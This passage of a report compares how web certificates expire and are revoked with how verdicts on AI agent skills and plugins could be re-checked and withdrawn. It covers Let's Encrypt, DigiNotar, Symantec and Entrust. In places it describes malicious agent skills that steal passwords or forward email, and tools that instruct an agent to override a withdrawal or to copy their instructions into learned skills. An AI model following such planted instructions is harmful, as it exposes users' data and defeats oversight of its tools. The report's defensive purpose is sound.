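These changes matter for a verdict on a skill or agent because one model may ignore a malicious instruction that its successor follows. The issuer should test again when the agent switches to another model version. If the provider doesn't announce a switch, the issuer has to compare new answers with saved ones, and small changes take many prompts to detect. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of malicious requests and a model update lowers this to 95%. The issuer would need about 280 requests before the update and 280 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

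### Expiry dates on web certificates

All these triggers depend on someone noticing a change. An expiry date, like those on web certificates, limits the harm when nobody does. The first industry rules allowed certificates to last up to 60 months. By 2020 the limit was 825 days, and certificate authorities were unwilling to shorten it further. Apple then forced them to accept a limit of 398 days (Ristić, 2025, *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty seven days*). They had to comply because so many people use Apple's devices.

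In April 2025, the industry agreed to go much further by passing the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which Apple had proposed. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for it, none voted against and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted supported it.

| Certificates issued | Longest lifetime | Oldest domain check the CA may reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
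| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The 200-day limit is now in force. Let's Encrypt is ahead of the timetable, having issued 90-day certificates since 2015. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that it chose 90 days because that was short enough to encourage automatic renewal but long enough to renew by hand. The default will drop to 64 days on February 10, 2027 (Let's Encrypt, *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026), and to 45 days in 2028. Website operators can already choose 6-day certificates. By 2028, Let's Encrypt will also stop reusing domain checks more than seven hours old, so nearly every renewal will need a new check.

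The ballot gives several reasons for the change. A certificate records facts as they stood when the authority checked them, and the older it is, the more likely those facts are to have changed. A shorter lifetime also limits the harm from certificates issued in error and helps the web replace a cryptographic method that turns out to be weak, a process that can otherwise take years. Browsers also enforce expiry dates far more reliably than they check for revocation, the withdrawal of a certificate before it expires.

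### Certificates that outlive control of a domain

The ballot cites *Stale TLS Certificates* by Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), which Ma also presented to the Forum in 2024. When a domain gets a new owner, the previous owner still has the private key and can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, provided they can intercept or redirect visitors' traffic. The researchers matched certificates with registration records for .com and .net domains and found 7.7 million certificates that were still valid after the domain had been re-registered. They pointed out that an attacker could buy a domain, get a 13-month certificate, and return the domain for a full refund.

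Hosting companies can have the same power, because many of them get certificates for their customers and hold the keys. Over three months in 2022, Ma and colleagues found 854,000 certificates that remained valid after customers had moved away from one company, Cloudflare. In *Managed TLS Under Migration*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) moved test domains away from four hosting platforms and kept connecting to the old servers. All four platforms continued to present the old certificate until it expired, and none revoked it.

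To estimate the benefit of shorter lifetimes, Ma and colleagues capped the lifetimes of the certificates in their data and counted the days on which the wrong party still held a valid one. For domains with new owners, a 215-day limit removed 36% of those days, a 90-day limit 87% and a 45-day limit 97%. These figures measure only the opportunity for misuse, because the researchers had no data on how often anyone misused a certificate. In a random sample of 100,000 affected domains, about 1% had a record of malicious activity that overlapped in time with the old certificate.

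This gap in the evidence lends some support to an objection from TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority that abstained. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* quotes TWCA's argument that the step from 100 days to 47 is too drastic because nobody can show users how much risk a 100-day certificate carries. The simulation suggests that a cut from 90 days to 45 would lower the remaining exposure from 13% of the original to 3%. Whether this justifies the added burden depends on how many attacks it would prevent, which can't be determined from the research.

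Two Japanese authorities worried about that cost and whether customers could automate in time. TWCA also feared that some sites would give up encryption instead. Helme thinks that is implausible and argues that renewing certificates by hand is already impractical when they last 90 days. IdenTrust, an American authority, accepted shorter lifetimes for ordinary certificates but saw no proven security benefit in shortening the lifetimes of certificates that also name a company.

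An expiry date on a plugin's badge would have less effect than one on a certificate unless agents enforced it. A browser shows a full-page warning when a certificate expires, but an agent that ignored the date would keep running the plugin. Enforcing the date could stop an agent in the middle of someone's work, so the agent should warn the user well before a verdict expires.

### How often to re-examine

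Suppose that a share *r* of approved tools turns bad each year, and that the issuer detects every bad tool when it re-examines it, but not before. If the issuer re-examines every tool every *T* years, a bad tool stays approved for *T*/2 years on average, so about *rT*/2 of approved tools are bad at any moment. If *r* is 2%, that share is 1% with yearly checks (0.02 × 1/2) and 0.13% with checks every 47 days (0.02 × (47/365)/2).

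| For a marketplace of 10,000 tools | Yearly checks | Checks every 47 days |
|---|---|---|
| Bad tools listed at any moment | 100 | 13 |
| Average time before removal | Six months | 23.5 days |
| Examinations a year | 10,000 | About 77,700 |
| Work at ten minutes each | 42 working weeks | 324 working weeks |

In both cases, 200 tools turn bad each year, so the extra checks shorten the harm but don't prevent it. The marketplace makes about 780 extra examinations a year to have, on average, one fewer bad tool listed at any time. It could avoid most of this work by checking only the riskiest tools often. Examining most tools yearly, and every 47 days the 1,000 that can read passwords or send email, would take about 16,800 examinations a year.

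Even checks every 47 days are slow compared with some attacks. The malicious version of postmark-mcp had been out for nine days when OSV listed it, so a check at a random point in a 47-day cycle would have had a 19% chance (9/47) of falling within that time. The Paperclip skills were malicious for 22 days, which gives a 47% chance. To stop attacks like these, an issuer needs to examine new versions before agents install them. Regular checks are more useful against slow changes, such as an unreported sale or a website that turns malicious after a tool comes to rely on it.

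Real examinations also miss some bad tools. If each examination misses a bad tool with probability *m*, independently of earlier ones, the share of bad tools rises to about *rT*(1/2 + *m*/(1 − *m*)). With *m* at 50%, that is 3% for yearly checks and 0.39% for checks every 47 days. But when the same scanner rereads the same file, its misses are far from independent, so a tool that passed once will probably pass again. A different scanner or a human reviewer would help more than another run.

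### Renewal without re-examination

If the issuer renews verdicts without looking at the tools, *m* is 100%, and renewing every 47 days works no better than renewing yearly. About 2% of tools turn bad each year and the issuer removes none of them, so after five years 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%, are bad. TRUSTe, for example, missed annual reviews, so websites had current seals based on old checks.

Shorter certificate lifetimes work because renewal usually involves a new check. In the tests by Ganiuly and colleagues, the old hosting platforms got no new certificates after the domains moved because they could no longer pass the check. But Ma and colleagues point out that if a certificate authority reuses an earlier check, it can issue a certificate that is already out of date. This is why the ballot shortens both certificate lifetimes and the period in which domain checks can be reused.

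The ballot is less strict about the company names in some certificates, which authorities may reuse for up to 398 days after checking them. A 47-day certificate issued in 2029 could therefore name a company that the authority last checked more than a year earlier. A badge for an AI tool could mislead users in the same way unless it shows both its expiry date and when the issuer last examined each claim.

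## Withdrawing an attestation

When somebody notices that a verdict is wrong, the issuer should revoke it at once instead of waiting for it to expire. For an installed tool, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The issuer learns that a verdict may be wrong, through a rescan, an outside report or a warning from the maker.
2. It decides whether to withdraw the verdict, for which versions and from what date.
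3. It publishes the withdrawal, signed and in a form that software can read.
4. The news reaches every relying party, including people who installed the tool months ago and never went back to the marketplace.
5. Each relying party stops its own copies and repairs any damage they did.

The issuer controls the first three steps. The fourth has troubled web certificate authorities since the 1990s.

### Revocation lists and live queries

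The web's first method of withdrawing certificates was the revocation list. A certificate authority signs a list of the certificates it has withdrawn, and browsers download it. These lists can grow suddenly in an emergency. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that let anyone read parts of a web server's memory, sometimes including its private key. Cloudflare had its customers' certificates revoked as a precaution and reported that the authority's list grew from 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes.

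The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) avoided the long download. The browser sent the authority a query about one certificate and received a signed answer, such as "good" or "revoked". But the query revealed to the authority which site the person was visiting, and the check took time. Langley, a Google engineer, reported in *Revocation Checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) that successful checks took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second.

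When a revocation check got no answer, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway. If they had refused, a breakdown at one authority would have blocked access to every site that used its certificates. Refusing would also have caused problems on hotel Wi-Fi, where the login page may need a certificate before the guest is online and able to check it.

This leniency defeats revocation when it matters most. A thief who can use a site's stolen key already controls the visitor's connection, for example through a Wi-Fi hotspot, and can usually block the OCSP query too. Langley compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. In 2009, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that an attacker could also send an unsigned "try later" reply, and browsers would continue connecting.

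One attempted fix was stapling, in which the website fetches a recent signed answer and presents it with its certificate. A thief can leave the answer out unless the certificate is marked so that browsers require one. heise online's *Schedule published* reports that stapling did not catch on with browser makers.

### CRLite and very short certificates

Firefox now stores the revocation data on the user's machine. A system called CRLite compresses the authorities' lists enough for the browser to hold all of them, and Mozilla keeps them current with about 300 kilobytes of updates a day. Because the browser looks up each certificate locally, there is no query to block and no authority learns which sites the user visits.

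The original design relied on Bloom filters, compact structures that never miss an item on a list but sometimes report an item that isn't on it. Public logs of certificates let Mozilla find those errors in advance. With five million revoked certificates, a billion valid ones and a 1% error rate, it would work like this:

1. The first filter holds the five million revoked certificates. It also wrongly matches about ten million valid ones.
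2. A second filter holds those ten million exceptions. It wrongly matches about 50,000 revoked certificates.
3. A third filter holds those 50,000, and further filters correct the remaining errors until there are none.

The browser checks the filters in order and stops at the first one that doesn't match the certificate. The certificate is valid if that filter is the first or third, and revoked if it is the second or fourth. Mozilla has since moved to a more compact kind of filter.

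Mozilla had been testing CRLite since 2020, according to the CRLite research project. Ristić (2025), in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, suggests that Let's Encrypt's plan to abandon OCSP may have prompted Mozilla to finish the work. Industry rules had allowed certificate authorities to drop OCSP since August 2023, though Microsoft still required it for a time, according to Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service*. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025, and now publishes only revocation lists. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason for ending the service.

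An attacker who can block a browser's updates can still hide a recent revocation from it. Expiry limits how long this works, because a stolen six-day certificate stops working within six days even if the browser never receives the revocation. Industry rules don't require authorities to revoke certificates with such short lifetimes.

These improvements mainly protect people who use browsers. Insufficient Coffee (2020), a blog about CRLite, noted that many other programs don't check for revocation because their makers think a revoked certificate is unlikely and the consequences would be small. An agent often connects to outside services through such programs, so it may accept a certificate that Firefox would reject.

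### How well revocation has worked

Heartbleed tested the whole procedure, because operators of vulnerable sites had to assume that someone had copied their keys. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) reports that, among popular sites, over 73% of vulnerable certificates had not been replaced three weeks after the disclosure, and over 87% had not been revoked. Revocations fell sharply at weekends, even right after the announcement, which suggests that much of the work was manual.

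Browsers ignored many of the revocations that did take place. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that 8% of the certificates servers presented had been revoked. No browser checked all of them in its default settings, and mobile browsers checked none. Chrome's built-in list covered 0.35% of all revocations. Google chose the entries, so the list may have held the most dangerous cases, but revoking a certificate gave most site operators little protection.

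Revocation is harder for signed software than for websites. A web certificate matters only at the moment of connection, but people run signed programs for years. Windows therefore still accepts a program after its signing certificate expires if a trusted timestamp shows that the developer signed it before then. If someone steals the signing key, the authority has to choose a date from which signatures made with it are no longer valid.

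Imagine a developer who signs one genuine program a week for 20 weeks. A thief steals the key at the start of week 8 and signs one malicious program a week from then on. The authority learns of the theft at the end of week 20, when an investigator finds the malware signed in week 11.

| Signatures stop counting from | Malicious programs still accepted | Genuine programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| End of week 20 | 13 | 0 |
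| Start of week 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Start of week 8 | 0 | 13 |
| Start of week 1 | 0 | 20 |

The authority would choose week 8 if it knew when the theft took place, but it usually knows only about the malware that has turned up. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found in *The Broken Shield* that authorities had set some revocation dates too late, so malware still had a valid signature after the revocation. Authorities also took about 171 days on average to revoke a stolen certificate after malware signed with it appeared.

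A marketplace faces the same choice when a thief takes over a publisher's account. It is better placed than a certificate authority because it can store every release and the time of each upload. It could suspend all releases since the last one the publisher is sure of, then restore the genuine ones after comparing them with the publisher's copies.

### Three million certificates and one camera

On February 29, 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in its software. Domain owners can publish a record naming the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domain, and an authority must check this record shortly before issuing a certificate. If a request covered several domains whose records needed a fresh check, the software checked one record several times and skipped the others. The bug affected 3,048,289 certificates, 2.6% of those then active.

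Industry rules gave Let's Encrypt five days to revoke all the affected certificates. It revoked about 1.7 million, most of which the sites had already replaced, but left more than a million in place past the deadline because revoking them would have broken working websites. Late revocations were among browser makers' reasons for dropping another authority, Entrust, in 2024. But nearly all of the affected Let's Encrypt certificates were harmless. Let's Encrypt could check the domain owners' records, and it gave priority to revoking 445 certificates for domains whose records did not allow it to issue them. Any it did not revoke would expire within 90 days.

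In August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image came from. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would also sign pictures it had not taken, including AI-generated ones. Nikon suspended the signing service and then revoked every certificate it had issued, so genuine photographs lost their proof of origin along with any fakes.

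An earlier cut-off date would not have saved those photographs, because the flaw had been there since the launch. Leaving the certificates in place would have let anyone with a fake image claim that Nikon vouched for it. But withdrawing them could look like evidence that a news photographer who had relied on the signature had forged an image. A notice such as "the issuer can no longer vouch for this image" would be fairer than "invalid".

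A marketplace would be in Let's Encrypt's position if it discovered that its scanner had skipped long files for three months. If each verdict included the scanner's version and the files it could not read, the marketplace could identify the affected skills and rescan them, starting with those that can access passwords. Without those details, it would have to withdraw every verdict from those months or leave some bad ones in place.

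### What happens to installed skills after a takedown

ClawHub can hold, hide, quarantine or revoke a listing, and OpenClaw's program will not install or update a release that ClawHub has marked malicious or blocked. OpenClaw documents no automatic check of skills after installation. Its *Skills CLI* describes a command that looks up ClawHub's stored verdict on an installed skill, but the user has to run it. To remove the skill, the user runs a command in a separate ClawHub program and confirms the deletion.

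A popular skill can therefore remain in wide use after it leaves ClawHub. Rotifer's *ClawHub Top50 scan* found that the most-downloaded skill (311,000 downloads) and the third most-downloaded (170,900) were no longer available through ClawHub's download service. ClawHub had labelled both "suspicious". Downloads overstate the number of active copies, but nobody outside ClawHub can tell by how much. ClawHub would struggle to contact everyone affected, because OpenClaw's software reports an uninstallation only if the user is logged in, and even then only on a best-effort basis.

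According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's program skips pinned skills when it updates everything else and refuses to update them individually. Pinning protects a user from a malicious new version, but it also keeps a bad old version in place after its author has fixed it. A withdrawal should therefore override a pin, even though an ordinary update should not.

If a marketplace removes a plugin and records the removal in its catalogue, recent versions of Claude Code drop the plugin from the user's settings at the next start and show a notice, as Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains. The notice states that the plugin has left the marketplace, but the catalogue entry can't include a reason, so the user can't tell a retired plugin from one that stole passwords. Sessions that are already open keep the plugin until someone restarts them. If automatic updates are off, the user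 probably won't see the notice until they refresh the catalogue.

Employers have stronger tools. According to Anthropic, an organisation that turns off skills for its Claude accounts also removes the skills and plugins that had synced to its members' copies of Claude Code. This works, but it removes good skills and plugins along with the bad.

Users of Cursor, another coding agent, have had trouble removing even plugins and marketplaces they had added themselves. One wrote on the company's forum, in *There is no way to remove a broken custom plugin*, that an imported marketplace remained after they deleted Cursor's folders. Another, in *No way to delete a personal marketplace from the UI*, found that a typed command could remove the marketplace but the program had no button for it. Both complaints concern broken or unwanted imports, not malware, but someone trying to stop a malicious plugin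 would need the same controls.

Since February 2026, publishers have been able to mark a server in the official MCP Registry as "deprecated" or "deleted" and add a message of up to 500 characters, according to a copy of the registry's code on GitCode. Model Context Protocol advises other sites that copy the registry to keep this status current, and says they may prefer to drop deleted servers. The status alone changes nothing on a user's machine. In *When a Server You Use Is Deleted*, mctx, a company that hosts MCP servers, tells users of Claude, Cursor and Codex to remove the server's entry by hand.

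The company hosting a remote server can cut off every user at once by shutting it down. Deleting a server's public package doesn't stop copies already installed on users' own machines. Koi pointed out that after postmark-mcp's developer deleted it from npm, installed copies could still forward people's email.

Copies of a withdrawn item can also survive in public backups. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* reports that skills removed from the ClawHub marketplace stayed in its public backup on GitHub. People who cloned the backup also received the malware. An issuer has to remove a withdrawn item from its own mirrors before it can expect others to remove their copies.

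### What an agent keeps after the skill is gone

Deleting a skill's folder doesn't undo what the skill has done. Gen Digital's *Trusted skills verified by Gen Threat Labs* advises anyone who has installed a dangerous skill to remove it, replace any exposed passwords and keys, and look for unusual files, processes and network connections. A stolen key still works after the skill is gone, so replacing the key can matter more than deleting the skill.

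Agents also keep instructions in places that ordinary programs don't have. By default, OpenClaw's agent detects on its next turn that a skill has disappeared, but text from the skill may still be in the current conversation. If a user removes a skill from OpenClaw's personal library, sessions that had already selected it keep their copy. OpenClaw agents can also write "learned" skills for themselves, and these take effect immediately. An agent that had followed a malicious skill could have copied its instructions into a learned skill, where a search for the original's name or hash would not find them. OpenClaw records each change to a learned skill and saves the previous version, so a user can review the changes made since the bad skill arrived and reverse them.

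A useful withdrawal notice would therefore give the affected hashes, the dates on which the skill was harmful, the data it could reach and the steps for cleaning up. In *Security*, OpenClaw commits to publicly disclosing faults in the ClawHub service when there is evidence of real harm to users or when users need to act, for example by replacing passwords. It is less clear whether a scanner's ordinary failure to detect a harmful skill counts as a fault in the service.

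### A withdrawal list for agents

Agent marketplaces could copy the best part of the web's solution, without its complexity, by publishing a list of the hashes of all withdrawn releases. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so a list of the 824 malicious skills that Koi had counted on ClawHub by mid-February 2026 would take about 26 kilobytes. Even 100,000 withdrawn releases would fit in 3.2 megabytes. An agent could download the full list daily and check it locally each time it loads a skill, so the marketplace would not learn which skills anyone uses.

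The marketplace would have to sign and date the list so that an attacker could not replay an old copy. The agent also needs a rule for when no new list arrives. Browsers had to be lenient in that situation because people often had a working connection to a site but not to the certificate authority. Most agents depend on a model that runs on a company's servers, and that company could send the list over the same connection. If the model's answers get through but the list does not, something is wrong. The agent could warn the user after a day and suspend skills with access to passwords after three days. An agent with a model on the user's own machine would need a longer limit, because it may be offline for legitimate reasons.

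Claude Code already does one check of this kind. It compares a marketplace's name with a list of reserved names every time it loads the marketplace, and stops loading a third-party marketplace if Anthropic has since reserved its name.

A list of hashes matches only exact copies, so the marketplace still has to screen new uploads. It could also list publishers, but that would disable their harmless skills, including any published before a thief took over the account.

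### Wrongful withdrawals and appeals

As withdrawal becomes more effective, a mistaken withdrawal does more harm. VirusTotal (2026) had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills by early February and found hundreds with malicious characteristics, but many of the skills it flagged as dangerous were carelessly made, with poor security practices or outright vulnerabilities. Careless authors need a warning and time to fix their skills, whereas a skill written to steal has to be stopped at once.

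How much evidence an issuer needs depends on what it plans to do. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged skill is malicious, *H* the harm that prompt action would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). Suppose *H* is $5,000 and suspending a harmless skill costs $50 a day.

| Action | *C* | Evidence needed (*p*) |
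|---|---|---|
| Suspend for one day | $50 | 1% |
| Suspend for 30 days | $1,500 | 23% |
| Remove permanently, at a cost of $5,000 to users and the author | $5,000 | 50% |

In the earlier example of a marketplace with 100,000 skills, 2.3% of skill-vetter's flags were correct. By these figures, one flag would justify suspending a skill for a day but not a month. The marketplace would then have to review each flagged skill within about two days, but one person would need 27 weeks to check every flag. To keep the work manageable, the marketplace could suspend only skills that a second, different check also flags.

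ClawHub offers publishers several ways to challenge a decision. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, a publisher whose version is blocked as malicious can download the stored scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. Staff can lift a hold if they confirm it was a false positive, and someone who has lost an account can use an appeal form. Some account penalties are automatic. ClawHub checks daily for signs of abuse, warns a publisher who reaches the threshold for a ban, and may act without further review if the signs persist after a deadline. It does not use less certain signals in this process. OpenClaw sets no time limit for answering an appeal, though a wrongly blocked publisher loses users while waiting.

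ClawHub's moderators also have an agent skill for their own work. skills.sh's *clawhub-moderation* (2026) requires a stated reason for each moderation action, forbids the agent to bypass audit logging, and normally requires confirmation. These records would let a second person judge an appeal, which is better than having the original moderator review their own decision.

Disabling an installed tool is usually safer than deleting it. A disabled tool can't run, but the user can get it back after a successful appeal, and an investigator can still examine it. In 2009, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles because the seller had no right to publish it. Amazon refunded the customers, but its chief executive apologised for how it had handled the problem. Users should be able to override a withdrawal over copyright or a broken rule. For confirmed malware,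 the override should be harder to reach, and the agent should not be able to use it, because a malicious tool could instruct the agent to do so.

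## Removing an issuer that has failed

An issuer can withdraw a bad verdict only if it knows which of its verdicts are bad. After a break-in it may not know, and after years of broken promises nobody may believe what it says. Relying parties can then distrust the issuer and refuse some or all of what it signs, even if most of it is accurate. Browser makers have removed several certificate authorities (CAs) this way. The best-documented case is DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that collapsed in 2011.

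### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar, which started in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries, sold website certificates, legally binding electronic signatures and certificates for government services. The security company VASCO bought it for €10 million in January 2011 (Lamandé, *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V*, 2011), and an intruder broke in that June. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues at the security firm Fox-IT reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip* (2012).

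| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 17 | The intruder breaks into DigiNotar's web servers |
| July 1 | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the CA servers |
| July 10 | The intruder issues the first false certificates, including one for all of Google's sites |
| July 19 | DigiNotar notices and starts revoking false certificates |
| July 22 | Last known traffic from DigiNotar's network to the intruder |
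| August 4 | Mass interception of Google users in Iran begins |
| August 28 | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a Google forum |
| August 29 | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| September 3 | The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| September 20 | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar kept its CA servers in a locked room that staff entered with a hand scan and a PIN, but the intruder reached the servers over the network. In *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Prins (2011) found that one weak password opened all of the servers and that those Fox-IT had examined ran no antivirus software. The signing keys were stored in a separate device and worked only after an employee activated them with a smartcard, but log entries suggest that staff had left some keys active.

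DigiNotar had an automatic daily check that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. The check had been out of order, and when it worked again on July 19 it exposed the first false certificates. By July 27 DigiNotar had revoked 332. It hired an outside firm to investigate and believed the problem was over. It did not tell the browser makers. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates, for names that included Skype, the Tor Project and the CIA. There may have been more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs on the CA servers.

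The false Google certificate was missing from DigiNotar's records, so the company didn't know it had to revoke it. When a browser checked a certificate, DigiNotar's status service followed the standard of the time and returned "good" for any certificate the company hadn't revoked, even one it had no record of issuing. The service returned "good" for the false Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses.

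About 95% of the requests came from Iran. The attackers probably fed false entries to the servers that translate site names into network addresses, sending people to imitations of Google's sites where the attackers could collect passwords and read email. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share one address and some older browsers never sent these requests.

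The Gmail user saw a warning only because Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites. Browsers without such a list accepted the certificate.

### What a shorter lifetime would have changed

The false Google certificate lasted 50 days, from July 10 to August 29. Under the 47-day limit that takes effect in 2029, it would have expired on August 26, sparing people the last three days of an interception that had already run for three weeks.

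Expiry also does little until the issuer has shut the intruder out, because an intruder who can still issue certificates can replace each one as it expires. If DigiNotar's certificates had lasted six days, one issued on July 22 would have expired by July 28, a week before the mass interception began, though the attackers might then have started sooner. An intruder who controls the signing software might also prepare certificates with later start dates, one for each coming week.

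### The removal and its effects in the Netherlands

Microsoft removed two DigiNotar root certificates from its trusted list on August 29, and the other browser makers acted within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons for making the removal permanent: DigiNotar had known of false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody could say how many existed, and attackers were already using them.

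Mozilla had treated another authority, Comodo, more gently a few months earlier. Comodo had reported its false certificates at once, so Mozilla blocked those certificates and kept the company in its root store. Some readers objected to the difference, but another defended it, arguing that removing Comodo would teach other authorities to hide their mistakes.

CAs sometimes sign each other's keys, a practice called cross-signing, which gives a browser a second route to the same certificates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla has distrust for DigiNotar certificates* explains that Mozilla therefore had to block DigiNotar's intermediate certificates as well as remove its root certificate. Microsoft's *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (2011) reports that Microsoft blocked six more certificates that Entrust and GTE had cross-signed.

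The Dutch government assured Mozilla that the certificates DigiNotar issued for public services were safe, and Mozilla exempted them. The government withdrew that assurance after Fox-IT found that the intruder had also reached the server used to issue them, and Mozilla ended the exemption. Microsoft delayed its full block in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request, according to Forstrom's *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise* (2011). Dutch users who wanted the update sooner had to install it themselves.

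The government needed that week because DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, according to the trade magazine CIO. They protected DigiD, the login for tax returns and other public services. A website could switch to another authority within days, but automatic connections between computers took longer. The vehicle registry, for example, exchanged data with the police and insurers, and all of them had to change certificates at the same time or the connections would fail. Payments, the railways and Schiphol airport carried on as normal.

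IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that officials told citizens to return to pen and paper. According to Frantzen, the government also suggested leniency for people who filed their taxes late because of the problem. Three weeks before the bankruptcy, VASCO had predicted a "minimal" impact on DigiNotar's certificate business. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, blames poor security, weak oversight and the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage.

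### Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar's intruder could issue a certificate for Google without Google finding out. Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs to which anyone can add certificates but from which nobody can quietly remove them. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a near-final copy to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, usually within 24 hours.
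3. The CA puts the timestamps in the certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate without enough valid timestamps.
5. Domain owners, or monitoring services that work for them, search the logs for certificates they did not request.

The logs use hashes to make tampering visible. Suppose a log holds four certificates with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. It computes Hash(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) and Hash(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄), hashes those two values together, and signs the result, *t*. To prove that the first certificate is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₂ and Hash(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄), and anyone with the certificate can then recompute *t*. A proof for a log of *n* certificates needs about log₂ *n* hashes, which is about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, for a billion certificates. If the operator deletes or alters an old entry, *t* no longer matches the value that monitors saved earlier. A dishonest operator could still show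 different logs to different people, so monitors need to compare the signed values they receive.

If browsers had required certificates to be publicly logged in 2011, they would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's Google certificate unless it was logged. If the intruder had logged it, Google could have found it within about a day.

In September 2015, staff at Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, created a false certificate for Google as a test, without Google's permission. Google found it in the logs within days, and the resulting search found more than 2,500 other improper test certificates, most of them for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 1, 2016.

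Publication helps only if someone reads the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up domain names. All were in the logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025. Cloudflare runs a log and offers customers alerts about new certificates, but it admitted that its own monitoring did not cover this address properly. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse. Among the main root stores, only Microsoft's included Fina, which limited the danger.

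### Symantec, too large to remove at once

Symantec promised in 2015 to improve, but in January 2017 a post on a public mailing list identified more questionable certificates. According to Google, the number grew from 127 to at least 30,000 as Google's engineers asked further questions. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision.

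Google could not remove Symantec immediately, as it had DigiNotar. In January 2015, Symantec had accounted for more than 30% of all valid certificates. Immediate removal would have triggered warnings across the web, and Google feared that people would learn to click past them. If only one browser had acted, users would probably have blamed the browser.

Google's first plan, in March 2017, would have lowered the maximum lifetime of Symantec certificates in steps, from 33 months to nine. Website developers complained that they couldn't easily work out when their own sites would break. The final plan used fixed dates, as Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) sets out:

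- Chrome would reject certificates issued by Symantec's old systems after December 1, 2017.
- From April 2018, it would also reject those issued before June 1, 2016, when the logging requirement began.
- From October 2018, it would reject nearly all the rest.

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 as the most at risk. Symantec sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. DigiCert replaced the old certificates for free.

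In October 2018, Mozilla postponed the last step of Firefox's distrust of Symantec certificates because well over 1% of the million most popular sites had not replaced theirs (*Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*, 2018). The Register (2018) thought this figure was high and cited the researcher Scott Helme's count of only 1,139 such sites, about 0.1%. By either count, some operators had not switched despite more than a year of warnings and the offer of a free replacement.

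### Entrust, removed without a break-in

Entrust lost its place in Chrome's root store even though nobody had broken into its systems. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) also traces persistent problems back to 2020. Google requires a certificate authority's value to Chrome's users to exceed the risk of keeping it, and judged that Entrust no longer met this requirement.

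Entrust's account was milder. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) wrote that the company had misread industry rules, issued further faulty certificates while trying to fix the error, and then given customers more time to replace them than the rules allow. Wilkinson described the later errors as unrelated to security.

If that is right, Google burdened Entrust's customers over certificates that probably endangered nobody. Let's Encrypt had also missed a revocation deadline, in 2020, and remained trusted. The best argument for removal is that any CA in a root store can normally issue a certificate for any website, so browser makers need to know that it will follow the rules in an emergency. Most of their evidence is how it handles harmless errors. Entrust had also failed to fully carry out promised improvements, which Wilkinson conceded could have helped prevent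 the later incidents.

Google spared existing customers by rejecting only certificates issued after November 11, 2024. It relied on the timestamps from the public logs, because a CA writes the dates in its own certificates and can falsify them. The Chinese CA WoSign had falsified dates to get around an industry deadline, and browser makers removed it in 2016. Companies that used Entrust certificates on their internal networks could override Chrome's decision by installing Entrust's root certificate. In 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to another CA, Sectigo.

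### Removals in 2025 and 2026

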